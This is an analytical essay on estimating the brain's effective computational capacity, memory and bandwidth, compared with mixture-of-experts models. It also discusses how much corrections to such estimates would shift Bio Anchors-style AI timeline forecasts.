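A computer needs processing speed, memory, and bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data. An estimate of the brain's capacity may help determine how much of one a computer needs but be a poor guide to the others. This section first uses "effective capacity" to mean the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses each second, and later to mean the amount of each hardware resource a computer would need to do the same work.

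### Combining the corrections

The calculation below combines the corrections for silent synapses, low firing rates and failed releases. It uses round numbers for illustration and is not a best estimate for the human brain.

| Quantity | Nominal | Adjusted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^14 | none |
| Share that can transmit | 100% | 75% | 1.3-fold |
| Spikes per second | 100 | 0.5 | 200-fold |
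| Share of spikes that release transmitter | 100% | 30% | 3.3-fold |
| Result per second | 2 × 10^16 events | 2.25 × 10^13 transmissions | about 900-fold |

Correcting the firing rate accounts for a factor of 200 in the 900-fold gap, and the other two corrections together account for only about a factor of four. The nominal column uses Bostrom's rate of 100 spikes per second. With Tegmark's rate of one per second, the nominal result would be 2 × 10^14 and the gap would be only about ninefold. Most of the 900-fold reduction therefore comes from correcting an old guess about firing rates, and little of it comes from excluding unused wiring.

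Multiplying the percentages assumes they are independent, which may discount some synapses twice. If the 30% is an average over all synapses, and the quarter that can't transmit never release anything, then the 30% already accounts for them. The correct result would be 3 × 10^13 transmissions per second instead of 2.25 × 10^13. That error is small, but also discounting for redundancy could cause a much larger one. Suppose ten neurons carry the same message to a cell because each of their synapses works only 30% of the time. On average, three of the ten signals arrive. A reliable machine could replace all ten with one signal. Discounting tenfold for redundancy and then taking 30% for release failure would leave 0.3 of a signal, which is too little to deliver the message.

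Neuroscientists also disagree about whether failed releases are waste. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) suggest that failures, besides saving energy, may let a network sample from a range of possibilities, as some statistical algorithms do. Failures also resemble dropout, which switches off a random part of an artificial network at each training step so that it doesn't fit its examples too closely. These suggestions are not experimental findings. Carlsmith guesses that unreliable synapses are common mostly because reliable ones need more release sites and so use more energy.

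Removing the failures may not save a computer much work. A program could replace each unreliable synapse with a reliable one of 30% the strength, but it would still need an addition for every arriving spike. If it reproduced the failures instead, a simple program would have to draw a random number for every arriving spike to decide whether to skip it. The work depends on the number of arriving spikes, which is 10^14 per second in the illustration, or 7.5 × 10^13 without the silent synapses. Either figure is a safer estimate for processing speed than 2.25 × 10^13.

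### Carlsmith's overall range

Carlsmith considers it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. This is his range for synaptic events at 1 to 100 FLOP each, and similar ranges would cover learning and working out when neurons fire. Adding the three would give 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but he thinks that is misleadingly precise for such rough numbers. The three ranges also aren't independent, because he started from one FLOP per event and then checked how much a hundredfold margin would cover.

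At one FLOP per event, the nominal result of 2 × 10^16 and the adjusted 2.25 × 10^13 both fall inside his range, even though the correction lowers the estimate by a factor of about 900.

His median is about 10^15 FLOP/s, but it applies to running one particular type of brain model. The illustration has 10^14 events per second, so at 1 to 100 FLOP per event it needs 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is also 10^15 FLOP/s, but this agreement is weak support for his median because the illustration uses inputs near the middle of his own ranges.

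Carlsmith also thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks by some method, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. The second judgment rests partly on Landauer's principle, which implies that erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can replace that operation, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough.

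That isn't a strict limit, because computation can in theory avoid erasing bits. But hardware that does so is extremely hard to build, and there is little sign that the brain works that way. Carlsmith finds arguments from the brain's actual energy use more persuasive. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules of ATP per second, and Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten of them to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would put the brain below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Even that limit is loose, because by Lennie's figures a spike uses about 137,000 ATP molecules for each synapse it reaches. At ten molecules per FLOP, that would allow nearly 14,000 FLOPs each time a spike reaches a synapse.

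### Memory and bandwidth

To isolate processing speed, Carlsmith assumed that the computer had enough memory and bandwidth. A real computer might have too little of either, and its arithmetic units would then sit idle waiting for data.

The brain's activity determines how much arithmetic a computer has to do each second, but the computer's memory also has to store the connections of neurons that rarely fire. If silent synapses are a reserve for learning, the memory has to store them too.

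The table applies this to the illustration, which has 2 × 10^14 synapses and 10^14 synaptic events per second. It shows how many V100 chips would meet each requirement separately. Each chip performs 10^14 FLOP/s, holds 3 × 10^10 bytes in memory and can read 10^12 bytes per second from it. The table uses one byte for the strength of each synapse, as Carlsmith does.

| Requirement | Amount | V100 chips |
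|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at 1 FLOP per event | 10^14 FLOP/s | 1 |
| Arithmetic at 100 FLOP per event | 10^16 FLOP/s | 100 |
| Reading one strength per event | 10^14 bytes per second | 100 |
| Storing all strengths | 2 × 10^14 bytes | about 6,700 |

One V100 could do the simplest version of the arithmetic, but storing the synapses would take thousands. The V100 is old, and newer chips would reduce every number in the last column, but memory would probably still be the largest requirement. A cheaper machine could keep some of the synaptic strengths on slower storage, but the average synapse in the illustration receives a spike every two seconds, so the computer would need many of those strengths again within seconds.

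When Izhikevich simulated a brain, storing all the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he didn't have, so his program regenerated the anatomy at every time step. This uses less memory but more computation. It works only if a rule can reproduce the connections, so it wouldn't work for weights that depend on what a particular brain has learned.

The bandwidth required depends on neural activity and distance. Christiano gave Carlsmith a rough estimate that allows 10 bits per spike, about the information conveyed by a spike that is equally likely to occur in any of 1,000 one-millisecond intervals. This gives 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 across the whole brain. A V100 GPU exchanges data with its own memory at 10 times the first rate and with other chips at 300 times the second.

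Christiano argued that if two machines perform about equally well on something we can measure, our best guess should be that they perform about equally well on something we can't. Applied to bandwidth, this reasoning suggests that the brain has no more computing power than a V100, which performs 10^14 FLOP/s. Applied to memory, it suggests that the brain matches 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, the number needed to store 10^14 to 10^15 synapses at one byte each. Together, these would perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith hadn't checked the bandwidth figures and gave this method little weight, which seems right because the two estimates differ by a factor of at least 3,000.

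### How much a synapse stores

The best-known measurement suggests that storing a synapse's strength takes fewer than the 8 bits in a byte. Bartol and colleagues searched electron microscope images of the rat hippocampus for pairs of synapses connecting the same axon to the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have had the same incoming spikes and the same activity in the receiving neuron, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. The researchers measured the volume of each synapse's spine head, which correlates closely with strength. In 17 pairs from three rats, the two volumes were nearly identical, with a typical standard deviation of 8.3% of their average.

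The largest spine heads were about 60 times the volume of the smallest. To count how many sizes fit into that range, Bartol and colleagues gave each size an interval of about one standard deviation on either side of its average. An ideal observer could then tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. The number of sizes is

N = ln 60 ÷ ln(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

and log2(26) is about 4.7 bits per synapse. They call this a minimum, because measurement errors may have made the pairs look less alike than they are. But the sample is small and comes from one part of the rat brain.

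Synapses release transmitter so irregularly that the receiving neuron can't determine a synapse's stored strength to this precision from a single spike. If a synapse releases transmitter with probability p, averaging out the randomness to 8.3% takes (1 − p) ÷ (p × 0.083²) spikes. With the illustration's release probability of 0.3, that is about 340 spikes, or about 11 minutes at 0.5 spikes per second.

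The Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* overstates the increase in storage capacity. According to the article, researchers had previously assumed one to two bits per synapse, so the new estimate of 4.7 bits is only about two to five times as much. The number of distinguishable synapse sizes may have risen roughly tenfold, from a few to 26, but the information a synapse can store grows with the logarithm of that number.

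*Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same tissue with a different method and found that 288 spine heads fell into 24 non-overlapping size classes. Each synapse would store 4.59 bits if all the classes were equally common, but the actual distribution was slightly uneven, which reduced the estimate to 4.1 bits. The similar result shows that the estimate doesn't depend much on the statistical method, but it isn't a replication in new animals. *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2022) reports that capacity varies between regions and with long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in synaptic strength. Other estimates that Carlsmith cites range from 0.25 to 5 bits, and some researchers think a synapse may have as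 few as two distinguishable strengths.

At 4.7 bits each, 2 × 10^14 synapses store about 9 × 10^14 bits, or 120 terabytes. But a computer also has to store which neurons each synapse connects. Nowinski explains that the storage needed for a map of the brain's synapses depends on whether it records only which cells connect or also the location and size of each contact. A 2007 estimate by Fiala, which Carlsmith mentions, allowed 128 bits per synapse, with 8 for the synapse's state and 120 to identify the synapse and the two neurons. At 128 bits each, the same 2 × 10^14 synapses would need 3,200 terabytes, nearly all of it to record the connections. Many artificial networks don't need this extra storage because every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so a weight's position in a table shows which units it connects.

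### How much people remember

Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, reached a far lower figure in 1986 by testing memory instead of counting synapses. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words or short passages of music. Minutes or days later, they answered questions that even a vague memory could help with, such as true-or-false or multiple-choice questions. In many of the experiments, a second group answered the same questions without having seen the material, and the difference in scores showed how much the first group had remembered. Landauer converted this into bits and divided by the time spent studying.

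The rate was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, this comes to somewhat more than 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes. The synapse-based estimate is several hundred thousand times higher.

Merkle preferred Landauer's approach over multiplying the number of synapses by bits per synapse because the brain is highly redundant, and the existence of a synapse doesn't prove that it adds to memory. His objection is fair, but Landauer's figure leaves out much of what a brain has to store. As Merkle acknowledged, it doesn't cover skills such as riding a bicycle. It also doesn't include whatever allows a person to recognise a picture or understand a sentence, which the participants already had before the experiments. Landauer made this distinction in the title of a follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

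A machine that had to pass the same memory tests might need only a few hundred megabytes to store what it learned during them, plus an unknown amount for the ability to learn. So Landauer's figure is a poor basis for choosing how much memory to install. It does show that people recall very little per synapse, about one bit for every 100,000 synapses in the illustration.

### A comparison with mixture-of-experts models

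Many current AI models also store far more parameters, the numbers they learn in training, than they use at any moment. In a mixture-of-experts language model, some layers contain many small networks called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a router selects a few experts, and the computer skips the rest.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.75 billion parameters, of which 3.31 billion, or about 10%, are active for each token. In each of 23 layers, the router picks 6 of 128 experts, and one additional expert is always active. The experts hold 29.8 billion parameters, but only 1.8 billion are active at a time. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that activates 8 of 64 experts in each of 24 layers and also has about 3 billion active parameters.

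Such models show why processing speed and memory need separate estimates. The amount of arithmetic depends on the number of active parameters, but as *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out, all the parameters have to be in memory. At one byte each, the 31.75 billion parameters would roughly fill the memory of one V100. At two FLOP per active parameter, the chip could do the arithmetic for about 15,000 tokens per second, but if it handled one token at a time, it could read the active parameters from memory only about 300 times per second. Arithmetic is therefore the easiest requirement to meet, as in the brain illustration.

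The model's resemblance to the brain is limited, however, because it has the same number of active parameters for every token, while the share of synapses in use depends on the time window. At the illustration's rate of 0.5 spikes per second, random firing would activate about 5% of synapses in a tenth of a second, which is close to the 6% of expert parameters active for each token. Over a full second, it would activate about 39%.

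The model's router also switches whole experts, each a block of about 10 million parameters, on or off. Neuroscientists haven't found a single router of this kind in the brain. A skipped expert contributes nothing to the current token, but a neuron's silence can itself be a signal. A company can also serve many users at once, so that most experts are busy and each reading of an expert's parameters is used for several tokens, while a brain has only one user. Synapses change while the brain uses them, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training.

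### What "equivalent to the brain" could mean

Carlsmith argues that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" has no single meaning. He compares it to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. People can build a bridge out of bricks, but the question has no answer until someone explains what they want to know.

The hardware requirement could mean the fewest FLOP/s that would perform the brain's tasks by any method. The brain provides only indirect evidence about that number. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the tasks in a brain-like way, the minimum can't be higher, but it could be much lower. Christiano expected that the brain performs at least some tasks about as efficiently as possible and uses most of its resources on them. If he is right, the minimum for the full range of tasks may not be far below what the brain uses, but Carlsmith didn't investigate this.

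The brain's computational capacity could also mean the FLOP/s needed to perform tasks the way the brain does, but it is unclear how closely a program would have to resemble the brain. A program that simulated every ion channel would need vastly more computation than one that divided its work between two hemispheres, as the brain does, and used the most efficient methods available within each. Carlsmith found no principled way to decide how much resemblance between these two is enough. The same problem arises with a 6502 processor running the game Donkey Kong, which can be imitated transistor by transistor, gate by gate or at the level of whole circuits. None of these is uniquely the way the chip plays the game.

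For forecasting, the most relevant hardware requirement may be the FLOP/s needed by a system that people could find through training or engineering. But that depends on how they search, and on how much computation it takes to train the system as well as to run it.

Finally, the phrase could refer to the brain's speed rating as a computer. Christiano suggested that any such definition should give 10^14 FLOP/s when applied to a V100 chip. Counting the chip's transistors gives far too high a figure. Counting the operations needed to do the chip's current task most efficiently could give too low a figure, because the chip might be running a wasteful program. Carlsmith thinks this meaning either reduces to one of the first two or has its own problems.

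The illustration's 10^14 events per second fits best with the brain-like meaning, since it assumes that a computer handles each spike separately. It is little help in estimating the minimum, because a program that did the same tasks without spikes wouldn't have to process those events. A claim that hardware matches the brain is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks and how brain-like the method has to be. It should also include memory and bandwidth, since a single V100 meets the illustration's simplest arithmetic requirement but has less than a thousandth of the memory required.

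### The case for counting every synapse

The best argument for using total synapse counts is that capacity includes what a brain could do or learn, not only what it is doing now. If two brains have the same number of synaptic events per second, the one with more synapses could still hold more memories and skills that it isn't currently using. The total is also more stable, because most of the wiring stays the same when a person falls asleep or starts a new task, while the number of events per second changes.

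AI models provide some support. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a mixture-of-experts model's stored knowledge grows with its total parameters. Its example is Mixtral, an older model that uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token but matches the quality of Llama 2, which uses all of its 70 billion. *Tying the Loop* cites OLMoE, which uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token and can outperform conventional models trained with six to seven times as much computation. Judging either model only by the parameters it uses for each token would underestimate it.

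Parameters that are idle for most tokens also affect learning. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares models with the same number of active parameters but up to nine times as many in total. It reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more when trained repeatedly on the same data, meaning that they learn peculiarities of their training examples that don't apply to new ones. This is a disadvantage when data are scarce, but it suggests that the extra parameters store information.

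Bartol and colleagues found that small synapses matched their partners in size as precisely as large ones did. This suggests that weak synapses are not merely leftovers, since there would otherwise be little reason to control their size so carefully. The choice of which neurons to connect can also store information, as connection strengths do. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* calculates that if a new synapse can form at any of n places, choosing one stores up to log2(n) bits. With 1,000 possible places, that is about 10 bits, twice as much as the synapse's strength stores.

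But these are upper limits for an ideal observer who can inspect every synapse directly. The same paper stresses that a brain has to retrieve its memories through its neurons' spikes, and it may reliably retrieve much less than its synapses could hold. A total synapse count is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding how much memory a brain-like machine should have, though it probably gives too high a figure. It is a much worse basis for estimating processing speed, which depends on how often the neurons fire.

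## Whether better brain estimates improve AI timeline forecasts

Some forecasters estimate when AI will match people by asking how much computation the brain performs and when developers will be able to afford that much. If their figure for the brain is wrong, their date may be wrong too. But a better figure improves the forecast only if all of these premises hold:

- The capability of AI systems grows predictably with the computation that developers put into them.
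- The brain's computation shows roughly how much an AI system needs to match people.
- The brain's effective capacity is a better guide to that amount than its number of connections.
- The two measures differ enough to change the forecast date.

Effective capacity here means the FLOP/s a computer would need to reproduce the brain's synaptic activity, because forecasters have used it in that form.

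### How Bio Anchors used the brain

The most detailed forecast of this kind is a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, usually called Bio Anchors. A biological anchor is a quantity from biology used to guess how much computation it takes to train a human-level AI system. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 methods, then projected how quickly better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets would make that training affordable.

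Cotra used six anchors and gave each a weight. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published the medians and weights below in its 2022 guide to her report.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to age 32, with adjustments | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like model that learns from examples lasting up to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
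| Genome | A brain-like model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples lasting up to a million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples lasting up to a billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

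For the three neural network anchors, which carry most of the weight, Cotra took the brain's FLOP/s from Carlsmith, whose median was about 10^15. She then assumed that the model would have to be about ten times as large as the brain, in case artificial networks turn out to be less efficient (Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*). It would therefore perform about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words. The computation for training is then

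FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term, the horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to measure whether a small change to the model's parameters helped. This is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that plans research projects. The number of examples depends on the number of parameters, which Cotra inferred from the FLOP per subjective second, using the ratio between the two in existing networks. The brain estimate therefore affects the result twice, through the size of each calculation and through the amount of data.

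Most of the computation in these anchors comes from the amount of data. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the short-horizon median of 10^32 FLOP is 10^16 subjective seconds of experience, or about ten million childhoods. Karnofsky estimated that training a model of this size on tasks lasting days to months would have cost around a million trillion dollars when he wrote.

Cotra's calculation gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and she rounded the median to 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* notes that she also gave a more aggressive median of 2040 and a conservative one of 2090.

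Carlsmith assumed that neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second, so Cotra's brain figure already reflected realistic firing rates and needed little of the 900-fold correction from nominal to adjusted activity. The correction would matter much more for the forecasts Bostrom and Kurzweil published in the 1990s.

### One lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor makes the most direct use of a brain estimate. A person reaches the age of 32 after about 10^9 seconds, so with Carlsmith's median the total is

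10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives totals from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's median for this anchor was 10^28 FLOP, because she expected machines to learn much less efficiently than children. She also excluded totals so low that developers could have reached them by 2020.

Developers have since passed the unadjusted figure. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and Google trained PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that an Anthropic co-founder clarified that this total includes training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov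 guessed that Anthropic's largest models used more, perhaps 3 × 10^26.

A model trained with 10^26 FLOP has used as much computation as 100 childhoods, according to Carlsmith's median estimate for the brain. The equivalent is one childhood at the top of his range and 10,000 at the bottom. PaLM used more than two childhoods' worth by the median estimate but could not do an adult's work, so the unadjusted calculation gives too early a date unless the brain's true figure is near the top of the range.

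*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* views the comparison more favourably. It puts thirty years of human learning at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP and argues that networks trained with this much computation already capture much, but not all, of human intelligence. It suggests that memory traffic accounts for part of the gap. It estimates that the brain moves about one byte per FLOP, while graphics chips move one byte per 100 to 1,000 FLOP. If so, comparing only arithmetic makes the machines look closer to the brain than they are.

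A more accurate brain estimate would have made this simple forecast worse. At one FLOP per event, the nominal rate of 2 × 10^16 events per second gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP over 32 years, which the largest models of 2026 have probably passed. The adjusted rate gives about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which GPT-3 exceeded. Someone who expected human-level AI after one lifetime of computation would have expected it by 2020 with the adjusted figure and several years later with the nominal one. The nominal figure does better only because overstating the brain's activity happens to partly offset ignoring how much more data machines need.

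### Whether capability follows computation

Cotra's assumption that more computation would bring steady progress has held up well. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that AI improvement since 2020 has come largely from more computation, and that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and training computation, have mostly held. He counts only two sharp changes in AI trends. The size of training runs began growing faster around 2010, and the length of tasks that models can complete began growing faster around 2024, when developers started letting models compute for longer before answering.

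Broader measures also show the later acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A forecaster who measured the earlier rate accurately and projected it forward would still have underestimated later progress.

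Reinforcement learning can change a model's abilities without changing how well its underlying network predicts text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives examples from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of error in predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. The index scores came from different test set-ups, so small differences mean little, but the set-ups would not easily explain o3's twelve-point lead.

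Effective compute is meant to account for such changes by treating a better algorithm as if it multiplied physical computation. This works best when the multiplier is the same at every scale, but it often isn't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A forecaster who measured the gain only in small runs would underestimate it in large ones.

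Computation may also not be the only bottleneck. Karnofsky notes that developers have to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model a huge number of attempts at the relevant task, which could be too difficult for something like scientific research. Computation and capability are still linked, but the amount of capability that a given amount of computation produces has changed within a few years. Even a perfectly steady trend would show only how fast AI is improving. The brain estimate is supposed to show how much computation is enough to match people.

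### Whether the brain shows how much is needed

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that better estimates of the brain's computation can't improve forecasts of when AI will arrive. He compared forecasting from such estimates to predicting that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power the brain uses. Brains and computers use electrical power so differently that matching the brain's wattage is no evidence that a computer can match the mind, and he thinks the same is true of computation.

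He argues that AI's arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they know almost nothing about how much each level of knowledge requires. He thinks ignorance of any one of these factors is enough to invalidate a forecast.

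Yudkowsky was nonetheless confident that a skilled enough builder could match a human mind with fewer FLOP/s than the brain puts to good use. Neurons typically spike at most about 200 times per second, so anything a person does in a second or less must take few sequential steps, often estimated by neuroscientists at no more than about 100. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast processor can imitate 1,000 slow ones by doing their jobs in turn, but 1,000 slow processors can't always imitate a fast one, because some steps need the result of the step before. The fast machine can therefore use methods the brain can't. He also argued that reliable circuits can imitate noisy ones more easily than the reverse.

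Yudkowsky also calculates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows at body temperature. This is weaker support, because a brain could waste energy at every step and still take few steps. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* also disputes the premise, arguing that cells are close to the best achievable energy efficiency.

History partly supports the objection. Yudkowsky makes his case partly through an imaginary conversation in which Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec's actual forecast was more careful. In *Mind Children* (1988), he put the brain at 10^13 operations per second and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Supercomputers reached it by 2008, but nobody then knew how to program one to think like a person.

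Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defends Bio Anchors as a tool for informing views about timelines, not a complete method for producing them. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the specific weaknesses critics have raised but still finds the method useful. He argues that training one giant model by trial and error is an unusually wasteful route to human-level AI. If developers could afford even that by some date, they would probably have found a cheaper way by then, so the date is a soft upper limit on when human-level AI will arrive.

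This supports using biology but weakens the case for refining the brain estimate. A lower estimate would bring forward the upper limit on AI's arrival date, but even a loose limit can be useful, and an upper limit doesn't show how much earlier the real date might be. Yudkowsky expected AI well before the 2050s because researchers would keep looking for new approaches if the current one was going to take that long. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically right about the date, although the breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind hasn't come and existing methods have improved faster than Cotra expected.

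The record since 2020 therefore supports Yudkowsky's doubts about forecasting AI dates from biology more than his doubts about extrapolating computation. He argues plausibly that AI could need less computation than the brain, but he doesn't estimate how much less. An AI system might need a tenth of the brain's FLOP/s or a millionth, and measuring the brain more accurately would not show which.

### Whether effective capacity is the better guide

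Synaptic activity is a better basis than connection count for estimating the brain's processing speed, but training also depends on how many parameters a model has, and connection count may be a better guide to that number.

Cotra inferred the number of parameters from the brain's FLOP/s. If neuroscientists found that neurons fire ten times less often than Carlsmith assumed, Cotra's method would reduce the parameters as well as the arithmetic, although the brain would have just as many synapses and could store just as much in them. If a model needs one parameter for each synapse, the lower firing rate should reduce only the arithmetic. Developers can set the two separately, as they do in mixture-of-experts models. The genome anchor also separates them, but it bases the number of parameters on the size of the genome, which doesn't depend on how many synapses the brain has or how often its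 neurons fire.

One possible test of the estimates is to compare them with existing AI systems. Using Carlsmith's figures, Karnofsky reports that GPT-3 was slightly smaller than a mouse brain and would have to grow 100 to 1,000 times to approach a human one. He notes that this fits its behaviour, since GPT-3 wrote like a person who gives each word no more than a second of thought. An intern at Open Philanthropy found that AI systems could apparently do the most impressive things honeybees do, which fits the estimate that large models before 2020 were about the size of a bee's brain.

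These checks are too loose to confirm a particular figure. If the brain estimate were 900 times lower, GPT-3 would already have been about as large as a human brain in 2020. This is possible even though GPT-3 could do so little of what people do, because a brain-sized model with too little training, or the wrong kind, could easily perform that badly. Humans are also the only species known to have reached human-level intelligence, so nobody can compare several such species to see whether ability tracks synaptic activity more closely than the number of synapses.

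### How far a correction moves the date

If a new brain estimate divides the computation needed for training by k, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the forecast date moves earlier by

ln k ÷ ln g years

Tom Davidson published an extended version of Cotra's model in 2023. According to Alexander, Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, while the actual rate was about 10.7-fold. A 900-fold reduction in the training requirement makes the forecast date earlier by 5.3 years at the slower rate (ln 900 ÷ ln 3.6) and by 2.9 years at the faster one (ln 900 ÷ ln 10.7). The faster AI progresses, the less the brain estimate affects the date, because each year of progress closes more of any gap.

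The shift is larger if the amount of training data has to grow with the size of the model, as it does in the neural network anchors. A lower brain estimate implies a smaller model, which performs fewer operations per example and needs fewer examples because it has fewer parameters to learn. If data requirements are proportional to model size, a brain estimate ten times lower reduces both quantities tenfold and training computation a hundredfold. A 900-fold reduction in the brain estimate then reduces training computation 810,000-fold, which doubles the shift in years.

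| Change in the brain estimate | Factor | Years earlier, fixed data (3.6-fold / 10.7-fold growth) | Years earlier, data grow with model (3.6-fold / 10.7-fold growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out silent synapses | 1.3 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| Also leaving out failed releases | 4.4 | 1.2 / 0.6 | 2.3 / 1.3 |
| Largest discount for redundancy | 100 | 3.6 / 1.9 | 7.2 / 3.9 |
| Nominal to adjusted activity | 900 | 5.3 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 5.7 |
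| Top to bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10,000 | 7.2 / 3.9 | 14.4 / 7.8 |

Bio Anchors had already made most of the 900-fold correction, so the rest is too small to move its forecast by an important amount, such as five or ten years. The remaining factor of 4.4, for silent synapses and failed releases, moves the date by between seven months and a little over two years. This probably overstates the shift, because a computer still has to process a spike that releases no transmitter. Leaving out only the silent synapses moves the date by between six weeks and five months.

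Redundancy could matter more, but the hundredfold discount is very uncertain. Carlsmith's range is even wider. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how many operations to count for each synaptic event, which better counts of synapses and spikes would not resolve.

The combined forecast would move less than the neural network anchors alone. The lifetime and genome anchors scale linearly with the brain estimate. The evolution anchor doesn't use the human figure, because Cotra assumed that the average ancestor's nervous system did about as much computation as a nematode worm's.

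The forecast date is more sensitive to the brain estimate if growth slows. For the years after 2025, Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's economy. Together these imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 900-fold change with fixed data moves the date by about 7.5 years. If spending then stopped growing, the same change would move it by about 12 years.

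Uncertainty about horizon length affects the forecast much more than any correction to the brain figure would. Cotra's range runs from one subjective second to a billion, which shifts the forecast date by 16 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and by nearly 9 at 10.7-fold. She considered horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her report, and measuring the brain's synapses or spikes would not reduce it.

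### Where Bio Anchors went wrong

Alexander considers the median date about twenty years too late and attributes most of the error to underestimated algorithmic progress. His numbers come from a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. They didn't account for companies running each training job for longer, and they expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3.0.

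On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual growth. Its effect builds up every year, unlike an error in the brain estimate, which shifts the requirement once. Increasing training computation from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^35 FLOP takes nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and less than 12 at 10.7-fold.

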